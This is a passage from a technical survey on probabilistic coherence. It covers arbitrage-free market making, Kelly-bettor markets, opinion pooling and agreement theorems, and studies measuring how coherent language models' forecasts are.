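Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016), in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, try to remove all the remaining contradictions. They describe the possible outcomes with a short list of linear conditions on numbers that must be 0 or 1. In the basketball tournament, for example, Duke and Cornell would have met in the fifth round, so at most one of them could win five or more games. General-purpose integer-programming solvers can often find the best outcome under such conditions quickly, although some cases take exponentially long.

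Their algorithm starts with a few possible tournament results and finds the mixture of them closest to the current prices. The solver then searches for another result that would bring the mixture closer, and the algorithm repeats both steps, so it never has to list all 2^63 results. The algorithm measures distance so that the distance from the current prices to the nearest coherent prices equals the largest profit any trader could guarantee. It can stop before reaching those prices, once it has found a trade that is certain not to lose money.

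Kroer and colleagues replayed 63,689 bets from Predictalot and gave the solver up to 30 minutes for each correction. The solver first met this limit after 45 of the 63 games, when only 2^18 (about 262,000) tournament outcomes were still possible. In the median hour after that, the average logarithmic score for quantities such as a team's number of wins was 38% better than with the simpler repairs. For the combinations that traders had bought, the median improvement was 9%. Over the whole tournament, the median improvements were only 3.3% and 2.2%, because full correction began so late.

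Even before the first complete correction, the solver helped by finding bets that the finished games had already decided. Replaying all 22 days of trading took about five hours on an ordinary workstation. A faster computer or a longer time limit would presumably have allowed complete corrections earlier, but the computation still takes exponential time in the worst case.

### How accurate the prices become

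Removing contradictions makes better use of what traders know, but a market can't be accurate if they all know too little. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) compares the market price with the best individual trader. It assumes that every trader follows the Kelly criterion, which means betting the fraction of one's wealth that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth after the bet. A trader who believes an event has probability p when the price is m bets (p − m)/(1 − m) of her wealth on it if p is higher than m, and (m − p)/m against it if p is lower.

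The price at which these bets match is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by their wealth. Suppose two traders each have half the money, and their probabilities for an event are 0.8 and 0.4. The price is then 0.6. The first trader bets half her wealth on the event, and the second bets a third of his against it. If the event happens, she will have two thirds of the money and he will have one third. If they give the same probabilities on the next question, the price will be 0.67.

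Bayes' theorem gives the same result. An observer who at first thought each trader equally likely to have the right probabilities would now give her odds of two to one. The market thus updates as a Bayesian would, even if no trader changes her probabilities.

To measure accuracy, Beygelzimer and colleagues add up the logarithmic loss, ln(1/p), where p is the probability given to what actually happened. If L is the market's total loss, L_i that of trader i, and w_i her share of the money at the start, then

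$$L\le L_i+\ln\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

Each round multiplies her share of the money by the ratio of her probability for what happened to the market's. After any number of rounds, her share is therefore w_i·e^(L − L_i). This can't exceed 1, and taking logarithms proves the bound.

With 100 equally rich traders, the market's total loss exceeds that of the best trader by at most ln 100, about 4.6, however many questions there are. Over 1,000 questions, that averages at most 0.0046 per question, roughly the extra loss from assigning 0.597 instead of the best trader's 0.6 to an event that happens. A trader who starts with a millionth of the money can outperform the market by at most about 13.8 in total.

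The bound holds from the first round for any sequence of outcomes, including one chosen by an adversary. Logical inductors have no useful guarantee of this kind, but Kelly traders have an easier task, since they learn each answer before the next question. The theorem doesn't depend on where the probabilities come from, so the same limit of 4.6 would apply to 100 language models that started with equal amounts of money and bet by the Kelly criterion. But if all the models made the same mistake, the market price would be wrong in the same way.

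Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated 100 traders betting on an event with a true probability of 0.5. Each trader had a fixed belief, and these beliefs were spread at random between 0 and 1. Over 150 rounds the price closely followed the fraction of rounds in which the event had happened. In one run the event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, and the richest traders at that point were those with beliefs near 2/3.

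Many real gamblers bet only part of the Kelly amount to reduce their risk. This is equivalent to moving their probability towards the market price and then betting the full amount. When all the simulated traders bet a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price stayed volatile. It behaved like an average in which each round counted about 4% less than the next, so recent results had too much influence for an event whose probability never changed.

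### Contradictions on Polymarket

Polymarket, a large online prediction market, matches buyers with sellers, so traders must find most contradictory prices themselves. Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues estimate in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) that traders made about 40 million dollars from such prices during the period studied. Some of this profit came from contradictory prices within a single market, and the rest from trades across markets whose events were logically related.

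A complete search for such combinations is impractical, because comparing one market with n conditions and another with m would take on the order of 2^(n+m) checks. The researchers therefore compared only markets that were close in time and topic and had a plausible logical connection, and experts checked the results. The researchers could have missed contradictions between markets that looked unrelated, as could traders.

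By 2026, simple contradictions had become rare in at least one part of Polymarket. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026) reconstructed the offers to buy and sell during 173 NBA games from more than 75 million snapshots. It found only seven occasions during play when a trader could have made a sure profit within a single market, and these lasted a median of 3.6 seconds.

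Combinations of related markets offered 290 opportunities to profit, mostly in the last minutes of a game, with a median return of about 1%. In more than three quarters of these cases, a trader could buy only about 15 shares on average before the offers ran out. A 1% return on 15 shares that pay a dollar each is about 15 cents. Prices can evidently stay slightly incoherent when correcting them earns so little. A logical inductor's traders need no minimum profit, so low profit does not keep its prices incoherent.

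The two studies cover different markets and periods, so they don't show how much Polymarket as a whole has improved. In both, the profits went to traders who quickly spotted contradictions and needed no knowledge of politics or basketball. Dudík and colleagues wanted software to do this work so that a market would pay traders for information instead.

### Betting on claims that never settle

All these markets rely on someone eventually announcing what happened. There may be no such announcement for some questions, such as which of two language models is better at a certain task. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, propose that traders submit evidence as well as bets. When the question is which language model is better, each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer. Another language model checks the submissions, and traders who disagree with it can stake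 money on a dispute.

Once enough questions have come in, the market scores each model by the fraction it answers correctly, then draws the winner at random, giving models with higher scores better chances. With one possible setting, a model that scores 60% has about a 73% chance of beating one that scores 50%. The random draw keeps any single question from deciding the result. With 1,000 questions and the same setting, one more correct answer changes the odds by only about 1%, so a trader gains little by hiding evidence that hurts her bet. However, the price is a forecast of this procedure's outcome, which may differ from the truth if the submitted questions are unrepresentative.

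In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) consider claims that no finite amount of evidence can settle, such as the claim that war will one day end forever. A new war wouldn't refute it, and a thousand years of peace wouldn't prove it. Bets are easier to arrange on claims that evidence could prove or refute. A bet on "Bob will die" can pay out when he dies, and a bet on "Bob is immortal" can pay out immediately, on condition that the winner returns the money if Bob dies.

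Judging the claim by the evidence so far doesn't help, because on any day t, no war has yet followed day t itself. A rule that paid on this basis would treat the claim as true every day, even if wars continued forever. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that for claims with four or more alternations of "some" and "every", no computable rule produces payments that always converge to the truth.

One solution, following the logician Jaakko Hintikka, is to turn a claim such as "war will end forever" into a game. The holder of a share in the claim names a day, for example 1 January 2100. Her opponent names a later day and wins if there is a war on it. Otherwise the holder wins, and her share pays 1. In general, the holder chooses for each "some" in the claim, the opponent chooses for each "every", and each may name several possibilities at once. After finitely many moves, only a simple claim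 that someone can check remains. The price of a share is what traders will pay to play the holder's side.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe a market of polynomial-time traders for these games and prove that no trader can exploit it, much as in logical induction. Every price converges. The limit is 1 if some program can win the holder's side against every program that plays the opponent's side, and 0 if some program can always win the opponent's side. The market needs no axioms and can cover claims about the world as well as mathematics. A trader that relies on a particular mathematical theory gains influence only if the theory helps it win.

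The price may fail to reach 1 for a true claim if no program can play the holder's side well enough. One example is the claim that for every program there is a number N such that the program doesn't stop after step N. This is true because if a program stops at some step, that step can serve as N, and if it never stops, any number will do. In the game, the opponent picks a program, the holder names N, and the opponent wins by naming a later step at which the program stops. A program that always won for the holder would produce a suitable N for every program. Running each program for N steps would then show whether it ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this in every case. The theorems therefore don't determine where the price ends up. A logical inductor that uses the axioms of arithmetic gives the same claim a price that tends to 1, because the claim has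 a short proof.

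## Agents that pool or exchange their estimates

A prediction market combines its traders' beliefs through their bets. If the traders are Kelly bettors, the price is an average of their beliefs weighted by wealth. A group can also combine its members' probabilities directly with a formula, called opinion pooling, or the members can share their estimates and revise them. Pooling takes very little computation, but the wrong formula can turn coherent forecasts into incoherent ones.

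Suppose two forecasters give the three candidates in an election probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). One common method of pooling takes the geometric mean of their odds for each candidate separately. The first candidate's odds are 4 and 1/9, so the geometric mean is the square root of 4/9, or 2/3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.4. The second candidate also gets 0.4, and the third gets 0.1. These probabilities add up to 0.9 instead of 1. If they are used as prices for bets that each return $1 if the chosen candidate wins, a bettor can buy one bet on each candidate for $0.90 in total and collect $1 whoever wins, for a sure profit of $0.10.

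Simple averaging gives 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, which add up to 1. The average of coherent forecasts is always coherent, because an average of probability distributions is also a probability distribution. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) points out that the average of incoherent forecasts is usually incoherent. However, this average is never more incoherent than the individual forecasts are on average. Suppose changing each probability by at most 0.02 makes the first forecast coherent, and changing each by at most 0.06 makes the second coherent. The average of the two corrected forecasts is then coherent, and each of its probabilities differs from the original average by at most 0.04.

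A group might want a rule for pooling probabilities that treats every statement alike, uses only the members' probabilities for that statement, and keeps any probability on which they all agree. McConway in 1981 and Wagner in 1982 showed that only weighted averages meet these conditions and always keep coherent forecasts coherent. When A and B exclude each other, the pooled probability of "A or B" must equal the sum of their pooled probabilities, so the rule must multiply each member's probability by a fixed weight and add the results. This holds only if there are at least three possible outcomes. With two, the geometric mean of odds is also coherent. *Consensus in Motion* (2025) extends the result to many groups that consider only a limited list of statements instead of every combination.

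Averaging doesn't preserve shared judgments of independence. Suppose two forecasters both consider A and B independent. One gives each event a probability of 0.8, so 0.64 for both together. The other gives each 0.2, so 0.04 for both together. The averages are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.34 for both together, but independence would require 0.25. Under the averaged probabilities, learning that A happened would raise the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.68. This is reasonable for someone who thinks that one of the forecasters is right but doesn't know which, because A is evidence that the first forecaster is right.

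The result also depends on whether the group averages before or after learning that A is true. If both forecasters learn A first, they still give B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which average to 0.5 instead of 0.68. To get 0.68, the group would have to give the first forecaster four times as much weight as the second, because she gave A four times the probability. A market of Kelly bettors makes this adjustment automatically.

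Geometric pooling avoids both problems in this example. It takes the geometric mean of the forecasters' probabilities for each possible world, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Each of the four combinations of A and B gets 0.25, so A and B stay independent. The result is always coherent, even if the forecasters' own probabilities are not. But the method needs a list of all the worlds, which soon becomes too long to handle, whereas the group can average probabilities one statement at a time. The result also depends on how the group draws up the list. In the election, geometric pooling gives the third candidate about 0.15, although both forecasters said 0.1. If the list contained only "the third candidate wins" and "someone else wins", she would get 0.1.

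### Talking until they agree

Pooling treats each forecast as final, even though one forecaster's estimate may be evidence that another could use. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that honest, ideal Bayesians with the same prior cannot agree to disagree. Suppose two such agents, Alice and Bob, learn different things, but their current probabilities for some statement are common knowledge, meaning that both know the two probabilities, both know that both know them, and so on. Then the two probabilities must be equal.

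The proof uses the set of worlds that Alice and Bob's common knowledge leaves open. Alice's possible bodies of evidence divide this set into parts. Her probability for the statement is p in every part, because it is common knowledge that her probability is p. The probability of the statement over the whole set is therefore also p. The same argument with Bob's evidence shows that it is q, so p = q.

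Announcing one number each is usually not enough, because Bob may change his mind when he hears Alice's estimate, and she may then change hers. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), asked how long they must go on. If they take turns announcing their current estimates, they need at most

$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

messages before they are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. To be within 1/4 of each other with probability 3/4, they need at most 64 messages, however much each of them knows.

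The proof tracks the expected squared error of the estimates. Bob could adopt the estimate he has just heard from Alice, so his new estimate is at least as accurate as hers. Its expected squared error is lower than hers by exactly the expected squared difference between the two estimates. As long as the estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message lowers the error by more than δε². The error is at most 1 at the start and can't fall below 0, so the number of such messages is limited.

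Alice and Bob can also limit each message to two bits. They imagine a third person who hears the whole conversation but has no evidence of his own, and they announce only whether their estimates are well above his, well below his or close to his. The number of messages grows by at most a constant factor, although that factor is about 3,000 in Aaronson's proof.

Conversations between ideal Bayesians are unlike human ones. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him that she thinks the chance is 90%. If both are ideal Bayesians, then before Bob replies, Alice expects his new estimate to be 90% on average, the same as her own.

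These bounds limit the number of messages, but not the computation needed to produce them. If Alice and Bob each know n bits, an ideal Bayesian may have to consider 2^n possibilities for what the other knows. Aaronson therefore studies agents who can only calculate the quantity being estimated in a given world and sample at random from the worlds either agent would initially consider possible. Alice samples things Bob might know, then things he would think she might know in each case, and so on, with one level for every message. During the conversation, she gives more weight to samples that fit the messages so far. The agents also add random noise to their messages, because otherwise a message could depend on a difference too small for sampling to detect.

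If these agents take enough samples, even a referee with unlimited computing power can hardly distinguish them from ideal Bayesians. The number of sampling and calculation steps doesn't depend on n, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶). Even for agreement within 1/2 with probability 1/2, the bound exceeds 2^36,864 steps. Aaronson expected that later work could reduce the exponent.

### Agreement without accuracy

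Two agents can agree at once by ignoring their evidence and both saying 1/2, but two ideal Bayesians who use all their evidence can also agree at once on 1/2. Suppose Alice and Bob each see the result of a separate fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1, and have to estimate the probability that exactly one of the results is a 1. Whatever they see, both estimate 1/2. Neither learns anything from the other's estimate, so neither changes their own. Their Brier score is 0.25, but it would be 0 if they told each other their results. Pooling their estimates with any rule that respects unanimity also gives 1/2.

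Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, identify a condition that rules out such cases. Roughly, Alice's information must be worth no more to someone who already has Bob's than to someone who doesn't. Let σ be Alice's information and τ Bob's, and let S and T be sets of possibilities for σ and τ that a conversation might leave open. Writing μ for the best estimate given the information in its subscript, the condition is

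$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mu_{\sigma\tau}-\mu_{S\tau})^2\mid S,T\bigr]\le \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mu_{\sigma T}-\mu_{ST})^2\mid S,T\bigr]\qquad\text{for all }S,T.$$

The left-hand side measures how much learning σ changes the estimate of someone who knows τ. The right-hand side measures the same change for an outsider who knows only what the conversation has revealed. In the coin example, the left-hand side is 1/4 at the start and the right-hand side is 0, so the condition fails. If Alice and Bob instead had to estimate the fraction of 1s among the two results, both sides would be 1/16. Alice's estimate would be 0.25 or 0.75, which would reveal her result, and Bob could then give the exact answer.

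Under this condition, agents who reach agreement also reach accurate estimates. If a quarter of the mean squared difference between their two estimates is at most ε, each estimate has a mean squared distance of at most 10ε^(1/3) from the one they would reach by sharing all their information. To guarantee a typical error of at most 0.1, the estimates must typically differ by no more than about 0.00006. If the condition fails slightly, the error bound rises only slightly.

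### Calibration instead of ideal reasoning

These theorems assume ideal Bayesians with a common prior. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces that assumption with a form of calibration that efficient algorithms can achieve. In the paper's example, a doctor works with a predictive model trained on far more patients than the doctor has seen, but the doctor notices things that are hard to record as data. For each patient, the two take turns giving a probability until their probabilities are within ε of each other, and the outcome becomes known later.

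The condition is called conversation calibration. Across all cases in which the doctor has just said 0.7 and the model then outputs 0.4, the average outcome must be 0.4. The average must likewise match the model's number for every other pair of numbers and in every round. In practice, an algorithm groups the doctor's numbers into narrow ranges and allows small errors. It needs only the last number it received, not the whole conversation.

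When the parties are calibrated, resolving a disagreement reduces their error on average. In the cases just described, replacing 0.7 with 0.4 lowers the mean squared error by 0.3², or 0.09. As in Aaronson's proof, such reductions can't happen too often. If both parties are conversation-calibrated, then over a long enough series of cases, they agree within ε after at most 2/(δε²) rounds in a fraction 1 − δ of the cases. For ε = δ = 1/4, that is 128 rounds. If they recommend treatments instead of stating probabilities, the number of rounds is on the order of 1/(εδ), regardless of the number of possible outcomes. With n parties, the upper bound on the number of rounds grows in proportion to n.

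Collina and colleagues also give an efficient method for making any predictive model conversation-calibrated, which works for any conversation partner and any sequence of cases. The method needs on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) cases, which for ε = δ = 1/4 is about 260,000 times an unspecified constant. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day would need about 50 years to see 260,000. The doctor also has to be conversation-calibrated, which no algorithm can ensure.

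Conversation calibration doesn't guarantee that the parties use all their information. In the coin example, both could say 1/2 every time and satisfy it perfectly. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, therefore compare the final predictions with those of the best model that can use both parties' data, within some class such as the linear functions. They assume that whenever a joint model predicts better than a constant, some model that uses only one party's data also does, even if only slightly.

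Linear functions meet this assumption because a joint linear model is the sum of a part that uses Alice's data and a part that uses Bob's. If the sum is correlated with the outcome, at least one of the parts must be too. Models that can combine the two coin tosses violate the assumption, since the joint model can predict the outcome perfectly even though neither toss alone helps predict it.

Each party must also meet a stricter version of conversation calibration, in which none of the party's own models may do better than the party's prediction among the cases with a given pair of latest predictions. A long enough conversation then contains a round whose predictions neither party's models can improve much, even among cases that share the same prediction. By the assumption, no joint model can improve them much either, and the final predictions are at least as accurate as that round's. The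 average excess error over the best joint model therefore tends to 0 as the number of cases grows, provided the conversations slowly get longer. All the algorithms are efficient for linear functions.

Collina and colleagues prove that exchange can be necessary even when the best predictors are all linear. For example, let x and y be independent fair coin tosses, each 0 or 1. Alice sees x, Bob sees the total x + y, and they have to predict y. Alice first predicts 1/2, and so does Bob if the total is 1. No formula that pools these two numbers can recover y. But once Alice hears Bob's 1/2, she knows the total is 1 and can subtract x to get y. The 2024 protocol would end the conversation as soon as Bob says 1/2, because the two predictions match. The 2025 protocol avoids this by continuing for a fixed number of rounds.

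This example violates the condition of Frongillo and colleagues because Alice's information is useful only when combined with Bob's. The 2025 assumption therefore covers more cases. It also gives the result that, under any common prior, ideal Bayesians who have reached agreement are at least as accurate as the best linear function of their combined data. This guarantees nothing in the original coin example, where the best linear function is the constant 1/2.

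Alice and Bob could solve that problem by sending one bit each, but they never solve it if they exchange only estimates. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that the assumptions of both earlier papers hold only in problems that a conversation of bounded length can solve. It gives a protocol that works under weaker assumptions and allows messages other than estimates.

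### Groups of language models

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues asked twelve language models to forecast questions from a forecasting tournament and pooled the forecasts by taking the median on each question. According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the accuracy of these medians was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 people. This doesn't prove that the two were equally accurate, since a test can miss a real difference.

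The same 2026 paper cites Brier scores from a 2024 benchmark as reference values. Expert forecasters with strong track records scored 0.096, the general public 0.121, and the leading language models of the time between 0.122 and 0.136.

Pooling helps most when forecasters make different mistakes. As with two of Kosoy's estimators, the average of two forecasts has a Brier score equal to the mean of their scores minus a quarter of the mean squared difference between the forecasts. For example, averaging the forecasts of a model that scores 0.12 with those of a near copy leaves the score at about 0.12. Averaging them with those of a weaker model that scores 0.16 lowers the score to 0.11 if the mean squared difference is 0.12. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) likewise reports that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more than a stronger but redundant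 one, and that methods trained to combine forecasts can outperform every model in the group.

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested whether discussion improves on pooling. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made forecasts on 202 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. In groups of three, each member made an independent forecast, then saw all three forecasts with their reasoning and forecast again. Some groups contained one copy of each model, and others contained three copies of the same model. Members of a group received either the same background information or different pieces of it. The table gives the average logarithmic loss of each group's median forecast, where lower is better and always answering 50% would give 0.693.

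| Group | Information | Before discussion | After discussion | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Different | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Same | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Different | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Discussion improved the forecasts of mixed groups by about 4%, and an analysis with Brier scores supported the main findings, but the evidence is weak. Only one of the four changes was statistically significant, and its p-value was not below 0.0125, the threshold under the usual correction for four tests. Mixing the models seems to have helped at least as much as discussion. Before discussion, the mixed groups' loss was lower than the single-model groups' loss by 0.024 with the same information and by 0.042 with different information, although Schneider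 and Schramm didn't test these differences for significance.

The experiment also couldn't show whether models pool information when they talk, because the background information didn't significantly improve even their independent forecasts. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) studies this question by varying how evidence is spread across a panel of models. The 2026 survey reports that models with different evidence copy each other less and revise their forecasts more substantially than models with identical evidence.

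The 2024 and 2025 experiments both scored medians on individual questions, and those scores can't show whether a group's forecasts for related questions are coherent. The median of three coherent forecasts is always coherent on a single yes-or-no question, but it may not be in a race with three candidates. If three models give the candidates probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the median for each candidate is 0.1. At those prices, a bettor can spend 0.3 on three shares, each of which pays 1 if its candidate wins, and collect 1 whoever wins.

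## Tests of coherence in language-model forecasts

The coherence of a model's forecasts has to be tested separately from their accuracy on individual questions, but the test doesn't require waiting for any outcomes. Researchers ask the model for the probabilities of logically related events, usually in separate sessions so that one answer can't influence another, and check whether a bettor could make a sure profit at those probabilities.

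Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, borrowed such a test from psychology. They gave four models, including GPT-4, 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. For each pair they asked for the probabilities of A, B, "A and B", "A or B", and each event without the other. They then combined the answers into sums that are zero for any coherent forecaster, such as

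$$P(A)+P(B)-P(A\text{ and }B)-P(A\text{ or }B)$$

$$P(A)+P(B\text{ and not }A)-P(A\text{ or }B).$$

The models showed the same pattern as people. Sums with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms, like the first, averaged close to zero. Sums with one extra added term, like the second, were positive, and those with two extra terms deviated further.

Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern by a pull towards one half. Suppose a forecaster has coherent underlying probabilities but reports 0.8 times each one plus 0.1. If her underlying probabilities are 0.3 for A, 0.2 for B without A, and 0.5 for "A or B", she reports 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50. The second sum is then 0.34 + 0.26 − 0.50 = 0.10 instead of 0. The first sum stays at 0 because the added constants cancel, so it doesn't reveal the distortion. Larger models' sums were closer to zero, but none of the four models was fully coherent.

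### Checks on forecasting questions

Nobody can score forecasts about distant events until years later. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked whether coherence could serve as an early sign of accuracy. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and used a language model to write 1,000 more from news articles. All the answers were known by the time of the study, but the events happened after the models' training data ended.

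GPT-4o then turned these into groups of related questions, for example by negating a question or joining two with "and". Random pairing would have produced questions about unrelated topics, such as SpaceX's value given the size of Sri Lanka's rice harvest, so a model rated how relevant the questions in 2,000 combinations were to each other. The researchers kept the 200 highest-rated combinations for each check. Another model call rejected groups without the intended logical relation.

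The study used ten checks, including the three below. The correlations are between a model's violations and its Brier score, so a positive number means less coherent models tended to be less accurate. The last column gives the failure rate of o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, on questions from the forecasting sites.

| Check | Requirement | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news | o1-mini failures |
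|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is at most P(A) and at most P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% |

To score a violation, Paleka and colleagues imagine that a market maker using Hanson's logarithmic rule, with b = 1, quotes the model's probabilities. The score is the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee. If the model gives A a probability of 0.5 and "not A" 0.6, her best trade moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55, and she gains about 0.01 either way. In general, for answers p and q to a question and its negation, the score is

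$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)q}\right).$$

Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 also have a sum that is 0.1 away from 1, but their score is almost six times as high. The rule gives more weight to errors near 0 or 1 because a winning bet bought at 0.01 has a much larger return than one bought at 0.11. The researchers counted a check as failed if the score was at least 0.01.

Over all ten checks, the correlation with the Brier score was 0.62 for questions from the forecasting sites and 0.49 for those from the news. Some of this correlation may arise only because better models do better on both measures. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with the Brier score too, at 0.55 and 0.38. The study also covered few models and left out those that scored worse than always answering 50%.

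A forecaster who always answers 50% passes the negation check but fails the conditional one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. Passing a single check is therefore weak evidence of good forecasting. The method still applies, though the models tested are now out of date. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions that will be settled by 2028.

### Betting against stock forecasts

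Checks of this kind test one relation at a time. Andrews and Sarkar instead looked for the most profitable combination of bets on a whole set of answers. They showed each model a stock's last 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, and asked about the next day's return on the same scale. They divided the possible returns into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or more. These ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. They asked about each event in a separate session, for 100 stock-days between August and December 2025.

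In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a stock's return falling between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to it falling between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to it falling between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is only 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a share in each of the narrower ranges for 0.2611 and sell a third of a share in the wider one for 0.2722. The payoffs cancel whatever the stock does, so she keeps 0.0111 per unit staked. The smallest change that makes the probabilities consistent raises each of the first two by 0.0111 and lowers the third by the same amount.

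The average profit over the 100 stock-days ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A profit of 0.199 means that making the answers coherent requires changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. Rounding can't explain even the lowest average, because the models gave four decimal places and rounding alone could produce a profit of at most 0.00005. GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent than much newer and more advanced models in the test, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

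The fifteen models differed far less in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, perhaps because daily stock returns are hard to predict. The two rankings were still similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. However, some of the models were trained on data from after the sample period, which might have included information about the returns. This could have improved their Brier scores without making their answers coherent.

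### How the questions change the result

Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 answers, all but 19,600 of them from GPT-OSS-120B. They used this model to study how the profit depends on the questions and their wording, but other models may react differently.

Adding questions about two stocks at once, such as whether both would fall sharply, raised the average profit by 0.0024. Some increase was likely, because a bettor can ignore the new questions, so adding them never lowers her guaranteed profit. A score therefore measures coherence only on the events in the test, and a low score on a short list is only weak evidence of a low score on a longer one.

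To separate the effect of links between questions from the effect of their number, Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight questions, each covering the four ranges for one stock and four joint events. In the linked sets, the four joint events together made up one of the ranges, so their probabilities had to sum to that range's probability. In the other sets, the joint events belonged to different ranges. The profit was 0.00097 higher for the linked sets, and 0.0021 higher in a similar comparison across two days. More logical relations thus created more ways for the model's probabilities to be inconsistent, even with the same number of questions.

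Irrelevant remarks also had large effects. Before each question, the researchers inserted one of seven notes from the person requesting the forecast, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". Most of the notes raised the profit significantly, some to about ten times its usual level. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and one in which the requester admitted knowing little about forecasting but reported a gut feeling of about 70%. A forecaster might reasonably treat optimism as weak evidence about the stock, but she should then adjust all her probabilities consistently.

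Giving the model useful information didn't always increase the profit. The profit fell when the researchers listed how often the past returns had been in each range, but it rose sharply when they told the model to count these frequencies itself and start from them. It also rose when they named the company, and rose more when they added a news headline about it.

Asking about all 14 events in one session nearly eliminated the profit, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its complement together also reduced the profit, but asking about pairs of events with a weaker logical connection increased it. The model can evidently give consistent probabilities when it gets all the questions together, but this doesn't help people who ask one question at a time.

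Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little. In theory, averaging can't increase the profit, for the same reason that averaging several forecasters' probabilities doesn't make them more incoherent. But 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs, so there was little random variation to remove, and most of the model's incoherence was systematic.

### Newer models and hidden causes

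*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven more recent models on a harder task that required inferring an unstated fact from evidence. In one example, several newspapers report on whether a textile plant will close. Careful newspapers are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and the prompt includes each newspaper's track record. In separate sessions, Potash asked for the probability that the plant will close, the probability that a certain newspaper is careful, and the probability that the plant will close if that newspaper is careful and if it is careless.

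The answers must satisfy the law of total probability. In the example, the correct ones are 0.258 for a careful paper, 0.114 for closure if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The direct answer must then be

$$0.258\times0.114+0.742\times0.374=0.307.$$

Potash compares a model's direct answer with the sum calculated from its other answers. He measures the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where a gap of 0.1 corresponds to about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. He also repeats some questions in three wordings, to separate gaps that vary with the wording from those that persist.

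| Model | Average gap | Persistent part | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

The persistent part can exceed the average gap because Potash calculated it on a different set of questions and in a way that gives large gaps more weight. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came within 2 percentage points of coherence on average. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but Gemini's mostly persisted across wordings while GLM's mostly changed with them, so averaging over several wordings should reduce GLM's gap. The estimates are rough because the average gaps are based on 90 comparisons and the persistent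 parts on 83. The data for Opus, for example, are compatible with a persistent part of up to 0.14.

All seven models were nearly coherent on simple problems that stated every probability. The gaps were largest when the evidence used words such as "usually" and the claim combined several parts, each with its own reports. On these problems the average gap was 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. More reasoning didn't seem to reduce the gap, which showed no consistent change when different wordings of the same question led a model to reason for longer or shorter.

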